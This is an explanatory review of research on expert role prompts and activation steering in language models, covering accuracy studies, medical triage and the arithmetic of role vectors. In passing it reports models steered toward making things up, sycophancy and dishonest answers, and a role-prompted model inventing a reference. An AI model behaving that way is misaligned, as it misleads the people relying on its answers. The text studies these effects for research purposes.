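The best reply to the sceptics is that some models give worse answers than they could. GPT-3.5 often skipped its working on simple puzzles, and the role prompts of Kong and colleagues led it to reason step by step. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, and tested eight models on them. They used ten roles, such as a teenage boy, a married woman and a professor, each placed in one of two Nigerian states. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, gained 10.4 points on average under these roles. The roles contained no facts about proverbs or funerals,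 so the model had probably been underperforming without a role.

But this result was unusual. GPT-4o mini gained only 1.6 points in the same experiment, GPT-OSS 120B barely changed, and LLaMA 3.3 70B lost accuracy. GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5 points, though it often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Zheng and colleagues also found no general tendency for smaller models to respond more to roles. A teenage boy is unlikely to be an expert on funeral rites, so the gain for LLaMA 3.1 8B may have come more from a reminder of the setting than from a claim to expertise.

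In tests by Calderon and colleagues, even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often had to reason before they could recall a fact, so a chatbot's first answer doesn't always contain everything the model knows. Sceptics can still argue that a role does little to close this gap, and the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash support them. On 280 SuperGPQA questions that Kassis ran three times, the matching profile more than doubled the typical length of the model's reasoning, from about 600 tokens to about 1,300. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points, well within the range of chance. Getting GPT-3.5 to reason at all helped a lot, but getting a model that already reasons to do so for longer seems to help very little.

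### Why accuracy falls more easily than it rises

Suppose a model knows the answers to 75% of the questions on a test but answers only 70% of the questions correctly by default. Leaving lucky guesses aside, a role prompt could raise its score by at most five points but could lower it by as much as 70.

Roles that call for less knowledge than the default assistant has also outnumber those that call for more. Chatbots already answer as well-informed assistants, so "You are an expert" describes roughly what the model would do anyway. But a model that faithfully follows the prompt "You are a toddler" will get questions wrong.

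Roles unrelated to the task can also hurt performance. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents received demographic roles, such as an ethnicity or a region of origin. DeepSeek V3's accuracy in a card game fell by up to 26.2%, while results on operating-system and database tasks typically changed by only 2–5%. The larger changes came in tasks that needed planning over several steps, perhaps because an early mistake in such a task spoils the later steps.

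This asymmetry holds for roles in general, but it is much less clear for well-chosen experts. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles often helped or made no difference and only occasionally hurt, whereas irrelevant details such as names and colours frequently lowered accuracy. Unsuitable roles may also do less harm to newer models. In Kassis's tests, even a full profile from an unrelated profession lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by only about 0.3 points on average.

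### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which test a narrow part of what a cardiologist does and can't show whether a model would ask for missing information. An exam question would state that the patient has a mechanical valve and list warfarin among the options. A real patient might mention only a "valve replacement". A good cardiologist would ask which kind, because the newer blood thinners are often acceptable with a valve made from animal tissue but not with a mechanical one.

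The format can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the English version of the Igbo test, LLaMA 3.3 70B chose the right option 99.0% of the time. Uzor and colleagues also asked the models to explain a sample of the answers in their own words, and had native speakers grade the explanations. Most models' explanations showed a serious lack of cultural knowledge in both English and Igbo. Models could not have replaced the native speakers as graders, because the automated graders agreed with people about the quality of the language but not about whether the content was true to the culture.

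Kassis acknowledges that fixed marking rules can't assess the design of an experiment or the clarity of an explanation. This matters because roles seem to have their largest effect on open-ended answers, which became deeper in the study by Xiao and colleagues. Some of that depth is new knowledge for the reader. A patient learns something from a correct warning that was missing from the answer given without a role. Sceptics are right that the role adds no knowledge to the model, but "manner" is too weak a word for a change in what the reader learns.

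Extra detail is useful only if it is true, however. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) argues that final-answer accuracy can't capture the effects of a role, and compares answers to the same task with and without one. It measures the depth of expert content, whether the model completes the procedure, how strictly it follows instructions, and how often it adds unsupported specific claims about the real world. Such claims are a particular danger when the model is told to be a cardiologist, because cardiologists often cite doses and trial results, and a model can imitate that habit without getting the figures right.

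## The case for acting on internal representations

Supporters of steering propose measuring how a role prompt changes a model's activations, storing that change as a role vector, and adding it to the activations directly. They argue that this gives finer control than a prompt does and lets researchers examine what the role does inside the model. Computing the vector takes only two averages and a subtraction, but the result depends heavily on what the researcher averages.

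### How to make and use a role vector

A researcher with an open-weight chat model can build a cardiologist vector in four steps:

1. Write about a hundred questions and set some aside for testing.
2. Put each of the others to the model twice, once with "You are a skilled cardiologist" as the system prompt and once with the model's default system prompt.
3. Record the residual stream at one layer as the model answers, and average it over the tokens of each answer. Each answer is now a single list of numbers.
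4. Average the lists for the role, average the lists for the default, and subtract:

v = mean(role) − mean(default)

To steer, the researcher takes the role prompt away and adds a multiple of v to the residual stream, h, at the same layer while the model works on a new question:

h′ = h + a·v

The steering strength a sets how far the activations move, and a negative a pushes them away from the role. The researcher can also remove the direction altogether by ablation. This uses u, which is v scaled to length 1:

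h′ = h − u(u·h)

Here u·h means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in u and adding the results. This measures how far h lies along the role direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much.

Three numbers per token are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the researcher has only two questions and records these invented activations:

| | With the role | Without the role | Difference |
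|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (5, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 3) |
| Question 2 | (3, 4, 7) | (0, 5, 2) | (3, −1, 5) |
| Average | (4, 3, 5) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, 0, 4) |

The role vector is (3, 0, 4). The role raised the middle number on one question and lowered it on the other, so the two changes cancel out. A researcher who had used only the first question would have mistaken the change in the middle number for part of the role.

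Suppose that a new question, with no role prompt, produces the activations (2, 1, 1). Steering with a strength of 0.5 adds (1.5, 0, 2) and gives (3.5, 1, 3). A strength of 1 adds all of v, the difference between the role average and the default average, and gives (5, 1, 5).

Ablation uses the unit vector u, which is v divided by its length. The length of v is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5, so u is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The new activations have a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along u. Subtracting 2u, which is (1.2, 0, 1.6), leaves (0.8, 1, −0.6), which has no component along u.

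Ablation moves the model past its default state, further from the role. In the example, the average component along u is 6.4 units with the role and 1.4 units by default, and ablation sets this component to 0. If the ablated model does worse on medical questions, it may have lost something that it uses even when it plays no role.

### From pairs of words to occupations

Researchers first used this kind of subtraction on concepts much simpler than a profession. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the resulting vector to the activations near the start of a different prompt. The unmodified model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to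 be with you forever."

Computing a vector from a single pair of words takes almost no compute, but the vector captures every difference between the two words, relevant or not. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues developed a broader set of techniques, called representation engineering, for finding and editing concepts such as honesty and emotion.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each pair repeated the same two-option question, such as whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang, but ended with different answer letters. One letter matched the behaviour the researchers wanted to isolate and the other matched its opposite. They averaged the differences in activations at the answer letter, the only token that differed within a pair. This leaves little besides the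 behaviour and the letter itself, so the desired answer needs to be A about as often as B for the letter's effect to cancel out.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, automated the work of writing the examples. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the researcher supplies only a description of a personality trait in ordinary language. For sycophancy, the procedure runs as follows:

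1. A program uses the description to generate prompts that encourage flattery and prompts that encourage the opposite.
2. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and a second model grades how strongly each answer shows the trait.
3. The program averages the activations for the flattering answers and for the others, and subtracts.

The textbook suggests using negative strengths to suppress traits that fine-tuning introduced by accident. It also describes a later project that built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and combined them by adding them together.

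Occupations are harder to handle than traits because they have no opposites. A frank answer is a reasonable opposite to a flattering one, but for an occupation such as cardiologist, researchers have to choose what to subtract.

### Playing a chemist or reading about chemistry

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, built vectors for 29 roles without telling the model to play any of them. For each role, Claude 3.5 Haiku used short descriptions of people, such as a pharmaceutical chemist who analyses medical devices, to write 128 requests that such people would likely make. To get each role's vector, they averaged the activations of the model they wanted to steer over these requests and subtracted its average over 128 general requests.

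The resulting chemist vector might represent chemistry rather than chemists. It comes from requests that a chemist would make, so it might even represent being asked a question by a chemist. Steering the model towards the subject could improve its answers about chemistry as much as steering it towards the profession, so the distinction needn't matter to someone who only wants better answers, though it does matter to anyone who claims that the model has taken on the role.

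Sampedro Mazon and colleagues instead kept the subject matter constant by putting the same 90 questions to all six roles. For each role, 15 questions came from its own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. For each question, they subtracted the activations under the default prompt from those under the role prompt, which largely cancelled out the question's content. They then averaged the differences into a vector, giving the two groups of questions equal weight so that the vector would not mostly reflect how a role answers questions outside its field.

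This design is much better for isolating a role, but the vector also captures side effects of the prompt. In one of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B, the role prompt replaced the line that normally identifies the model. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may partly encode the absence of that line.

They also used only answers that scored at least 2 out of 3 for role expression, and gave higher-scoring answers more weight. This keeps answers that fail to express the role out of the average, but the scores don't measure whether an answer is true, so confident wrong answers can still get full weight in the vector.

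### Layer, tokens and strength

Once they have a way of making vectors, researchers still have to decide where to add them and how strongly. Their choices vary a good deal:

| Study | Layer | Tokens steered | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | One, found by testing | A few, near the start of the prompt | Found by testing, usually below 15 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | One, the 13th in the smaller Llama 2 model | All those after the prompt | Low enough to keep the text readable |
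| Potertì and colleagues | One, chosen separately for each role | All | 1 |
| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | 19th to 21st in Qwen, 12th in Llama | All those the model generates | 0.1 to 0.5 of the usual size of the activations |

Steering often works best in the middle layers. Early layers have done little to combine words with their context, and a change near the end leaves few layers to act on it. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for a behaviour and for its opposite began to separate about a third of the way through the model, sometimes suddenly. But the best layer depends on the concept. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, towards weddings, the steering vector worked best at layer 6, where the model produced wedding-related words more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without steering.

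Potertì and colleagues made a vector for every layer and for several token positions, then tested each on multiple-choice questions from the role's field. They kept the vector that raised accuracy most when they added it, provided that ablating it did not also raise accuracy. This is a sensible way to look for better answers, but it doesn't select for the role, because a vector that only made the model better at multiple-choice questions could pass.

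The choice of which tokens to add the vector to determines which parts of the computation it can affect. Adding it at every token can change how the model represents the question, much as a role prompt does. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues steered only the tokens after the prompt, so steering could not change the first token of each answer. This is a limitation for short factual answers. If the first token is the beginning of "apixaban", the vector is added too late to change the drug.

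Strength is the hardest setting to compare between studies, because the length of v and the usual size of the activations both vary by layer and by model. The vector in the worked example has a length of 5, which would be a very large push if activations typically had a length of 2.5 and a negligible one if they typically had a length of 100. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues therefore rescaled each vector relative to the usual activation size at its layer. They also tried random vectors of the same size, to check that the role direction, and not the size of the push, caused the effect.

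Activating a representation too strongly damages the text. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of strengths they used after both GPT-4 and human readers found that larger values made answers worse. A researcher therefore has to look for a strength high enough to change the answer but low enough to leave it coherent, and for some models and roles there may be none.

### Building a vector from separate features

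A role vector made from two averages is hard to interpret. It may combine medical vocabulary, formality, a tendency to list risks and quirks of the questions, and nobody can tell these apart by looking at the numbers. In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) instead used a sparse autoencoder to build their vectors from separate features.

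A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a token's residual stream into a long list of features, most of them at zero. The decoder rebuilds the residual stream by adding up a fixed direction for each active feature, and this direction is the feature's decoder vector. Wang and colleagues studied two roles, a maths teacher and a quiz contestant, both adapted from the work of Kong and colleagues on role prompts. They proceeded as follows:

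1. They took 1,000 questions from each dataset and ran the model on each question with and without a role prompt. They wrote five versions of the prompt for each role, so that the result would depend less on one choice of words.
2. They converted the activations into features and averaged each feature over the tokens. They left out punctuation and very common words, which appear in every role prompt but carry little meaning.
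3. They gave each feature a score, s = μ + β·δ. Here μ is the average rise in the feature's activation when the role prompt is present, δ is the rise in the share of questions on which the feature passes a set threshold, and β sets how much the second part counts.
4. They kept the 15 features with the highest scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, they chose these from about 131,000.
5. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by its average activation under the role prompt, and added up the results.
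6. They multiplied this sum by a steering strength, added it to the residual stream at the last token of the input, and rescaled the total to its original length.

For example, suppose a role prompt raises a feature's activation by 2 on average and makes the feature pass the threshold on 80% of questions instead of 20%. If β is 5, the feature's score is 2 + 5 × 0.6 = 5.

This version lets a researcher look up the 15 features on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues what features respond to, and leave out any that track something irrelevant, such as polite greetings. But it needs a sparse autoencoder already trained for the model, and it weights the features slightly oddly. Suppose a role prompt raises one feature from 10 to 11 and another from 0 to 1. If both make the top 15, the first gets eleven times the weight of the second, even though both rose by 1 and the first was already highly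 active without the role.

Rescaling keeps the activations at a normal size, but it does so partly by weakening everything else they represent. In the worked example, steering changed (2, 1, 1) to (3.5, 1, 3). Shrinking this to the original length gives about (1.82, 0.52, 1.56), so the middle number falls by almost half even though it has nothing to do with the role.

### Vectors from trained classifiers

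Subtracting averages gives the most weight to the numbers whose averages differ most, even if those numbers vary widely from one question to the next. A classifier can instead be trained to use whatever best predicts whether a concept is present. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for each layer, using as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept.

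Their classifier is called a recursive feature machine. It predicts the label of a new set of activations from labelled examples, and gives more influence to the examples that are closest. At first, all directions count equally towards the distance between two sets of activations. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Fit the classifier, f, to the labelled activations.
2. At each example x, calculate the gradient ∇f(x), which shows how the prediction would change if each number in x changed slightly. Then average the products of these gradients over the n examples to get a matrix:

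M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

In the next round, M defines the distance, so differences along influential directions count for more. After the last round, the researchers take the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which small movements change the prediction most, as the concept vector for that layer. To steer, they add each layer's vector at that layer, at every token. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so someone has to check which way along it leads towards the concept.

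Beaglehole and colleagues report that the method steered models towards some concepts that simpler contrasts could not. Successful steering is better evidence that a model uses a direction than accurate prediction is, but the direction may also affect other things.

The team's larger study, published in *Science* in 2026, is more relevant to expertise. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that the study covered 512 concepts, including a class of "experts" such as a medievalist and a social influencer. To find a conspiracy theorist vector, for example, the team used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. The steered model then explained a famous photograph of the Earth in the tone of a conspiracy theorist. This is good evidence that the vector can change tone and perspective, but it would take a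 different test to show that a medievalist vector improves answers about medieval history.

### Direct and indirect control

Potertì and colleagues describe a role prompt as indirect control. The model has to interpret the words "You are a physicist", and the result depends on what it learned about physicists in training. The rest of the text may weaken the instruction's effect. A vector moves the activations directly towards the physicist state, without a sentence to interpret. Potertì and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why their vectors affected accuracy more than role prompts usually do.

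The contrast between prompting a model and changing its activations directly is weaker than it sounds, because a vector made from role-prompted answers contains the model's own interpretation of the prompt. If the model has a poor idea of what a cardiologist does, the vector will reflect it. Potertì and colleagues avoid this by not using role prompts, but that makes it less clear that their vectors represent roles at all. Later layers also have to process the altered activations, and they may not do so the way they process the effects of a prompt.

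The argument about dilution is more convincing. A role prompt is a few tokens that compete for attention with everything else in the conversation, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite work in which the effect of system-prompt instructions drifted within eight rounds. A researcher can instead add a vector at the same strength to every new token, however long the conversation gets. Only experiments can show whether this makes the role last longer.

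Steering also offers a finer scale. A developer can write "be slightly more cautious" or "be much more cautious", but cannot know how far apart the model will place them. A steering strength can take any value, including a negative one. Panickssery and colleagues argue that this, together with averaging over many examples, should give better control than a system prompt alone. They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 13B Chat, on 50 multiple-choice questions each. The average probability that the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour was as follows for four of them:

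| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making things up | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The vector alone beat the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviours, and the two together beat the prompt alone on five. The most striking result was for making things up, where an instruction had no useful effect. But the test favoured the vectors, because Panickssery and colleagues built them from questions in the same format. Llama 2 is also an old model, and newer ones probably follow system prompts better. Still, prompts and vectors seem able to add to each other's effects, at least for simple behaviours.

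A bolder claim is that steering can reach abilities no prompt can. Turner and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from eloquent poets and from mathematicians who write awkwardly. The model may be capable of both eloquence and mathematics, but no author it learned from combined them, so it will give eloquent mathematics a low probability whatever the prompt. Steering might activate both abilities at once. This is a reply to the conditioning argument for role prompts, which holds that a prompt can only shift weight between kinds of author the model already knows.

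The imagined model is a pure imitator, but most current chatbots will write an elegant poem about prime numbers if asked. Beaglehole and colleagues combined concepts by adding their vectors and produced dishonest answers in Shakespearean English, but a prompt could plausibly elicit those too.

Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that models contain information their answers don't always reveal. Beaglehole and colleagues recall a case in which GPT-3.5 responded to a direct question that it didn't have the exact number of BBC staff, but gave the information in response to an indirect one. In UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the team presents its steering results as further evidence of this gap. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, a team member, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting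 cannot. The BBC case is evidence against the need for such a method, since a better question was enough to get the answer.

Vectors are also easier to examine than sentences. A researcher can measure the angle between the cardiologist vector and the surgeon vector, or monitor a role during a conversation by calculating u·h at each token. In the worked example, a reading near 1.4 would suggest the default assistant and a reading near 6.4 would suggest the cardiologist. A prompt provides no such reading, but a researcher can take one from a model with a role prompt as easily as from a steered model. Someone could therefore accept this argument for vectors and still assign the role with a prompt.

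Finally, supporters point out that steering takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector in under five minutes on a single graphics processor, and the vector adds no tokens to the prompt, unlike the long professional profiles that Kassis tested. But finding a good vector can take far more compute than making one. Potertì and colleagues used about 4,500 processor-hours to test their 29 roles across the layers and token positions of seven small models.

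## When a role prompt changes the answer

Expert roles barely change a model's accuracy on average, but in some cases they raise or lower it substantially. The effect depends on the task, the model, how well the role fits the question, and the wording and length of the prompt.

### What a role should and should not affect

Most studies of role prompts measure what roles do without first settling what they ought to do. *Principled Personas* starts from three requirements and attaches a score to each:

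1. A role with expertise in the subject should never make the model worse. The score is accuracy with the role minus accuracy without it.
2. An irrelevant detail, such as a name, should make no difference. The score is the change in accuracy under the most harmful detail in a set.
3. A relevant detail should change accuracy in the expected direction, so that a graduate does better than someone with a primary-school education. The score is Kendall's τ, which compares the expected ranking of roles with the actual one.

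τ is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, a model might score 70% as an expert in mathematics, 73% as an expert in algebra and 72% as an expert in group theory. More specialised experts should do better, so two of the three pairs are in the expected order and one is not. That gives τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

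The team tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in all. Some expert roles covered a whole task, such as "You are an expert in biology". Gemma 2 27B wrote others for each question, at three levels of specialisation, for example history, ancient history and Minoan civilization.

Depending on the model and the type of expert, these roles helped or made no significant difference in 78–100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best. Roles written for the question never significantly lowered its accuracy, and those with the middle level of specialisation raised it in 37% of tasks. The most specialised roles lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many. In the worst individual results, two models lost about 34 points on a puzzle about keeping track of objects as people swap them when the prompt called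 them experts in that skill.

A closer match between role and question helped, but only slightly. Each step up in specialisation added 0.8 percentage points on average, each step in education 0.7, and each step from an unrelated field towards the right one 0.2. Some of the gain from specialisation may come from hints in the role descriptions. One of the examples given to Gemma paired a question about the size of a pizza with "an expert in computing the area of a circle", which more or less names the method. Another, for a task where the model must rely on a passage rather than its own memory, described an expert who applies the passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That instruction would probably help without any mention of an expert.

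### Names and favourite colours

The team tested irrelevant details using twelve names and six colours, in sentences such as "Your name is Yumi" and "Your favorite color is green". Neither should affect a maths problem, yet the most harmful name or colour often lowered accuracy significantly, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Irrelevant details had a significant effect, including occasional gains, in 14–59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail. Developers often give their chatbots names, so this could easily happen in a real product.

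These figures exaggerate the typical risk, because each comes from the worst of six or twelve noisy scores, and the drop of almost 30 points is the most extreme among more than 4,000 combinations of model, task and detail. The team also extracted answers with fixed text patterns, so a detail that only changed the format of a reply could have counted as a loss of accuracy. But a regression across all the tasks showed a significant average drop for names and colours, so the problem is probably real, though much smaller than almost 30 points.

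In 3–14% of tasks, adding any of the names, or any of the colours, gave better results than the prompt without one. Twelve different names are unlikely to all help with algebra, so the extra sentence itself probably changed the answers, whatever it said. This could look like an effect of expertise in a study that compares an expert role only with a bare question.

Larger models were no less sensitive to irrelevant details. The team tried telling the models to ignore details irrelevant to the task, and also had them answer without a role and then revise the answer in character. Both approaches reduced the sensitivity of the two largest models, which have at least 70 billion parameters, but made smaller models less accurate. Revising also weakened the effect of relevant details, presumably because the models stayed close to their first answer.

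### Better science answers without better science scores

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that whether a role helps depends on the type of task. They evaluated six fairly small models on two very different tests, MMLU and MT-Bench. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, and another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers from 1 to 10.

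On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role prompt to 68.0% with a role prompt a few words long, and to 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. On MT-Bench, the long prompts raised scores in writing, role-play, reasoning (+0.40), extracting information (+0.65) and science (+0.60), but lowered them in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and maths (−0.10).

It looks odd that an expert role should improve science answers and damage knowledge, but the two tests measure different things. The science score on MT-Bench is a grader's opinion of ten open-ended answers. Hu and colleagues themselves put the gain down to a more structured format that suited the grader, and not to any new facts. MMLU has science questions too, and there the matching role never helped:

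| Model | Graded science answers: no role | With role | MMLU science accuracy: no role | With role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.95 | 8.55 | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.28 | 8.75 | 58.9% | 45.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.05 | 8.10 | 50.9% | 48.4% |

Even the gain in graded answers did not hold for every model. Mistral 7B scored lower in all eight categories of MT-Bench when given the matching expert role. One maths question was to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Mistral gave the correct answer, 35/36, without a role, but in the role of a mathematician it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

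Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into a mode of following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts from training, but they did not test this directly. It would explain why MMLU scores fell more with longer roles and in models with more training in following system prompts. But longer text might interfere for other reasons, and the division between tasks that need recall and tasks that need style is rather flexible. For example, maths scores fell, supposedly because maths depends on strict logic, while reasoning scores rose, supposedly because reasoning benefits from structure.

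The MMLU result has problems. For two of the four subject areas, social sciences and a miscellaneous group, the "expert" prompt described a helpful assistant. In the detailed results, Qwen2.5-7B scored the same with and without a role in science and humanities, so its whole loss came from the two areas where the role named no expertise. These identical scores also conflict with the paper's statement that accuracy fell in all four areas.

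With a helpful-assistant role, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% in social sciences, worse than guessing among four options, but still scored 68.0% on the miscellaneous subjects. The role is very unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge of economics and psychology. The study compared the probabilities of the letters A to D without letting the model write an answer, so the role may have skewed those probabilities. A small loss on tests of this kind is plausible, especially for small models, but these figures are poor evidence that a chatbot loses facts when someone calls it an expert.

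### How length and training change the effect

Length helped, by contrast, when the researchers wanted to change the model's behaviour. With a "safety monitor" role of about 150 tokens, one model refused 70.9% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), up from 53.2%. The short version, "You are a safety monitor", raised the refusal rate by only half as much. A long description can list the desired behaviour, which helps with refusals or tone but does little to help a model recall a fact.

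The match between role and task mattered least in two models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Almost any role raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, the main subjects of that training, and an expert role that matched the task helped no more than a random one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text prompted longer reasoning, similar to the early results for GPT-3.5.

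### How PRISM decides when to use a role

Since roles helped in some categories and hurt in others, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a method that tries to keep only the benefits:

1. The model writes questions suited to each of twelve roles, and answers each question with and without the role.
2. The same model compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped. The role wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
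3. The researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the winning answers without the role prompt.
4. They also train a gate, a small network that reads the activations at the last token of a question after the first layer. If the gate's output is at least 0.5, the adapter switches on. Otherwise, the original model answers alone.

PRISM therefore adds no role prompt when a user asks a question. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73–78% of safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

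The gate learns when a role makes an answer more appealing to the model, whether or not the answer is correct. In an early version, the model graded each answer separately, and Mistral 7B preferred the answers it gave as a mathematician 68% of the time, although the outside grader's maths score had dropped from 9.05 to 6.10. Comparing answers side by side reduces the model's bias towards long, elaborate replies, but the method still has no answer key. The gate also matters less than the design suggests. On Llama and Mistral, an adapter that was always on kept MMLU accuracy within 0.1 points of the original, so only Qwen, among the three ordinary chat models, needed a gate to protect its knowledge.

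### Emergency roles and routine patients

The clearest example of a role that both helps and harms comes from medicine. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical language models in the role of an emergency physician or an emergency nurse. The models read 1,466 emergency cases of suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases. For each case, they had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, get routine care or get emergency care.

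The emergency roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered it on the routine cases by about 10. Abdullahi and colleagues call such roles "behavioral priors", meaning that a role biases the model before it processes the details of a case. Here the bias was towards urgency, and medical roles increased the share of cases that a model labelled as emergencies by as much as 21 points.

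That leaning could explain most of the pattern even if the role doesn't improve medical judgment. If nearly all the patients in one group need emergency care and few in the other do, a model that answers "emergency" more often will do better on the first group and worse on the second. Better judgment would mean that the model, given the role, sends more of the patients who need emergency care to hospital without also sending more of those who don't.

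Adding an adjective did not reliably control this leaning. In one model, a "cautious" emergency physician labelled 72% of cases as emergencies and a "bold" one 69%. In another, the cautious physician labelled fewer cases as emergencies than the bold one, 85% against 87%. Someone who adds "cautious" to reduce missed strokes may therefore increase them.

The same study used 466 questions from patients to test safety advice. Three language models generally ranked the answers from medical roles as safer, more helpful and more accurate. One exception came from a 70-billion-parameter model. When the question invited it to practise medicine without a licence, its answers without a role ranked above those it gave as an emergency physician for both safety and helpfulness.

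Three clinicians, who were also co-authors but did not know which role had produced each answer, then compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the judgments in which they had at least 50% confidence. This supports medical roles, but it casts some doubt on the conclusion that the model graders were reliable. The graders had unanimously preferred the medical role in 25 of the pairs and the non-medical role in the other 25. Unless the confident judgments came mostly from the pairs where the graders preferred the medical role, the clinicians must have disagreed with the graders fairly often.

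### What happened with specialists

Abdullahi and colleagues did not test specialist roles, but other studies have. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* compared the roles of AI assistant, medical assistant, neurologist and "expert epileptologist" on epilepsy cases. Performance rose as the role became more specialised, by 13.68% for GPT-4 and 4.47% for Mixtral, both of which are now old models. Confidence also rose, by 9% for GPT-4 and 8% for Mixtral, so Mixtral's confidence grew more than its performance.

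The systematic review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a study closer to cardiology, in which a brief expert role raised accuracy from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven models. The questions were about guidelines for preventing endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves, in dental patients. The gain is much larger than those usually seen on general knowledge tests. It is the best evidence here that a role can help a model apply a medical guideline, though it covers only one narrow topic.

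Results were less encouraging for a newer model on harder decisions. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 gastrointestinal cancer cases that a real panel of specialists had already decided. They tried three specialist roles and simulated discussions among experts. The roles changed the language of GPT-5's recommendations but left the structure of its decisions much the same.

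### More expertise, less attention to instructions

Many requests to a chatbot ask for a document, and there a role can add content while making the model worse at following instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, and made a second version of each without the role. The researchers added the same explicit constraints to both versions, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. A program checked the constraints, and a grading model used a checklist for the content. The changes that came with a role, in percentage points of each scale, were as follows for five of the eight models:

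| Model | Following constraints | Expert depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

With a role prompt, every model gets much worse at following constraints, while the gain in depth varies widely. In one example, the user wanted a brief emergency guideline for heart failure, with no commas and with the title in double angle brackets. When prompted to act as a cardiologist, the model gave more expert detail but broke the constraints and invented a reference. Perhaps a role makes the model follow the conventions of the profession's documents rather than constraints such as avoiding commas.

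The invented reference was less typical. The researchers warn that roles lead to more unsupported details, but the average score for avoiding them changed by less than 2.5 points in every model, and improved slightly for GPT-5.4. The correctness scores also call for some caution because the grading model did not look anything up.

### Three requests to a cardiologist

Suppose a developer adds "You are a skilled cardiologist" to a current chatbot's system prompt. If a doctor asks which blood thinner suits a patient with a mechanical valve, the answer probably won't change, because a model that knows it is warfarin will usually say so without the prompt. Given the endocarditis result, the prompt could still help with less familiar guidelines. With the same prompt, a small model might lose a few points on a multiple-choice test. Naming a narrower speciality, such as anticoagulation for artificial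 valves, might help slightly more than "cardiologist".

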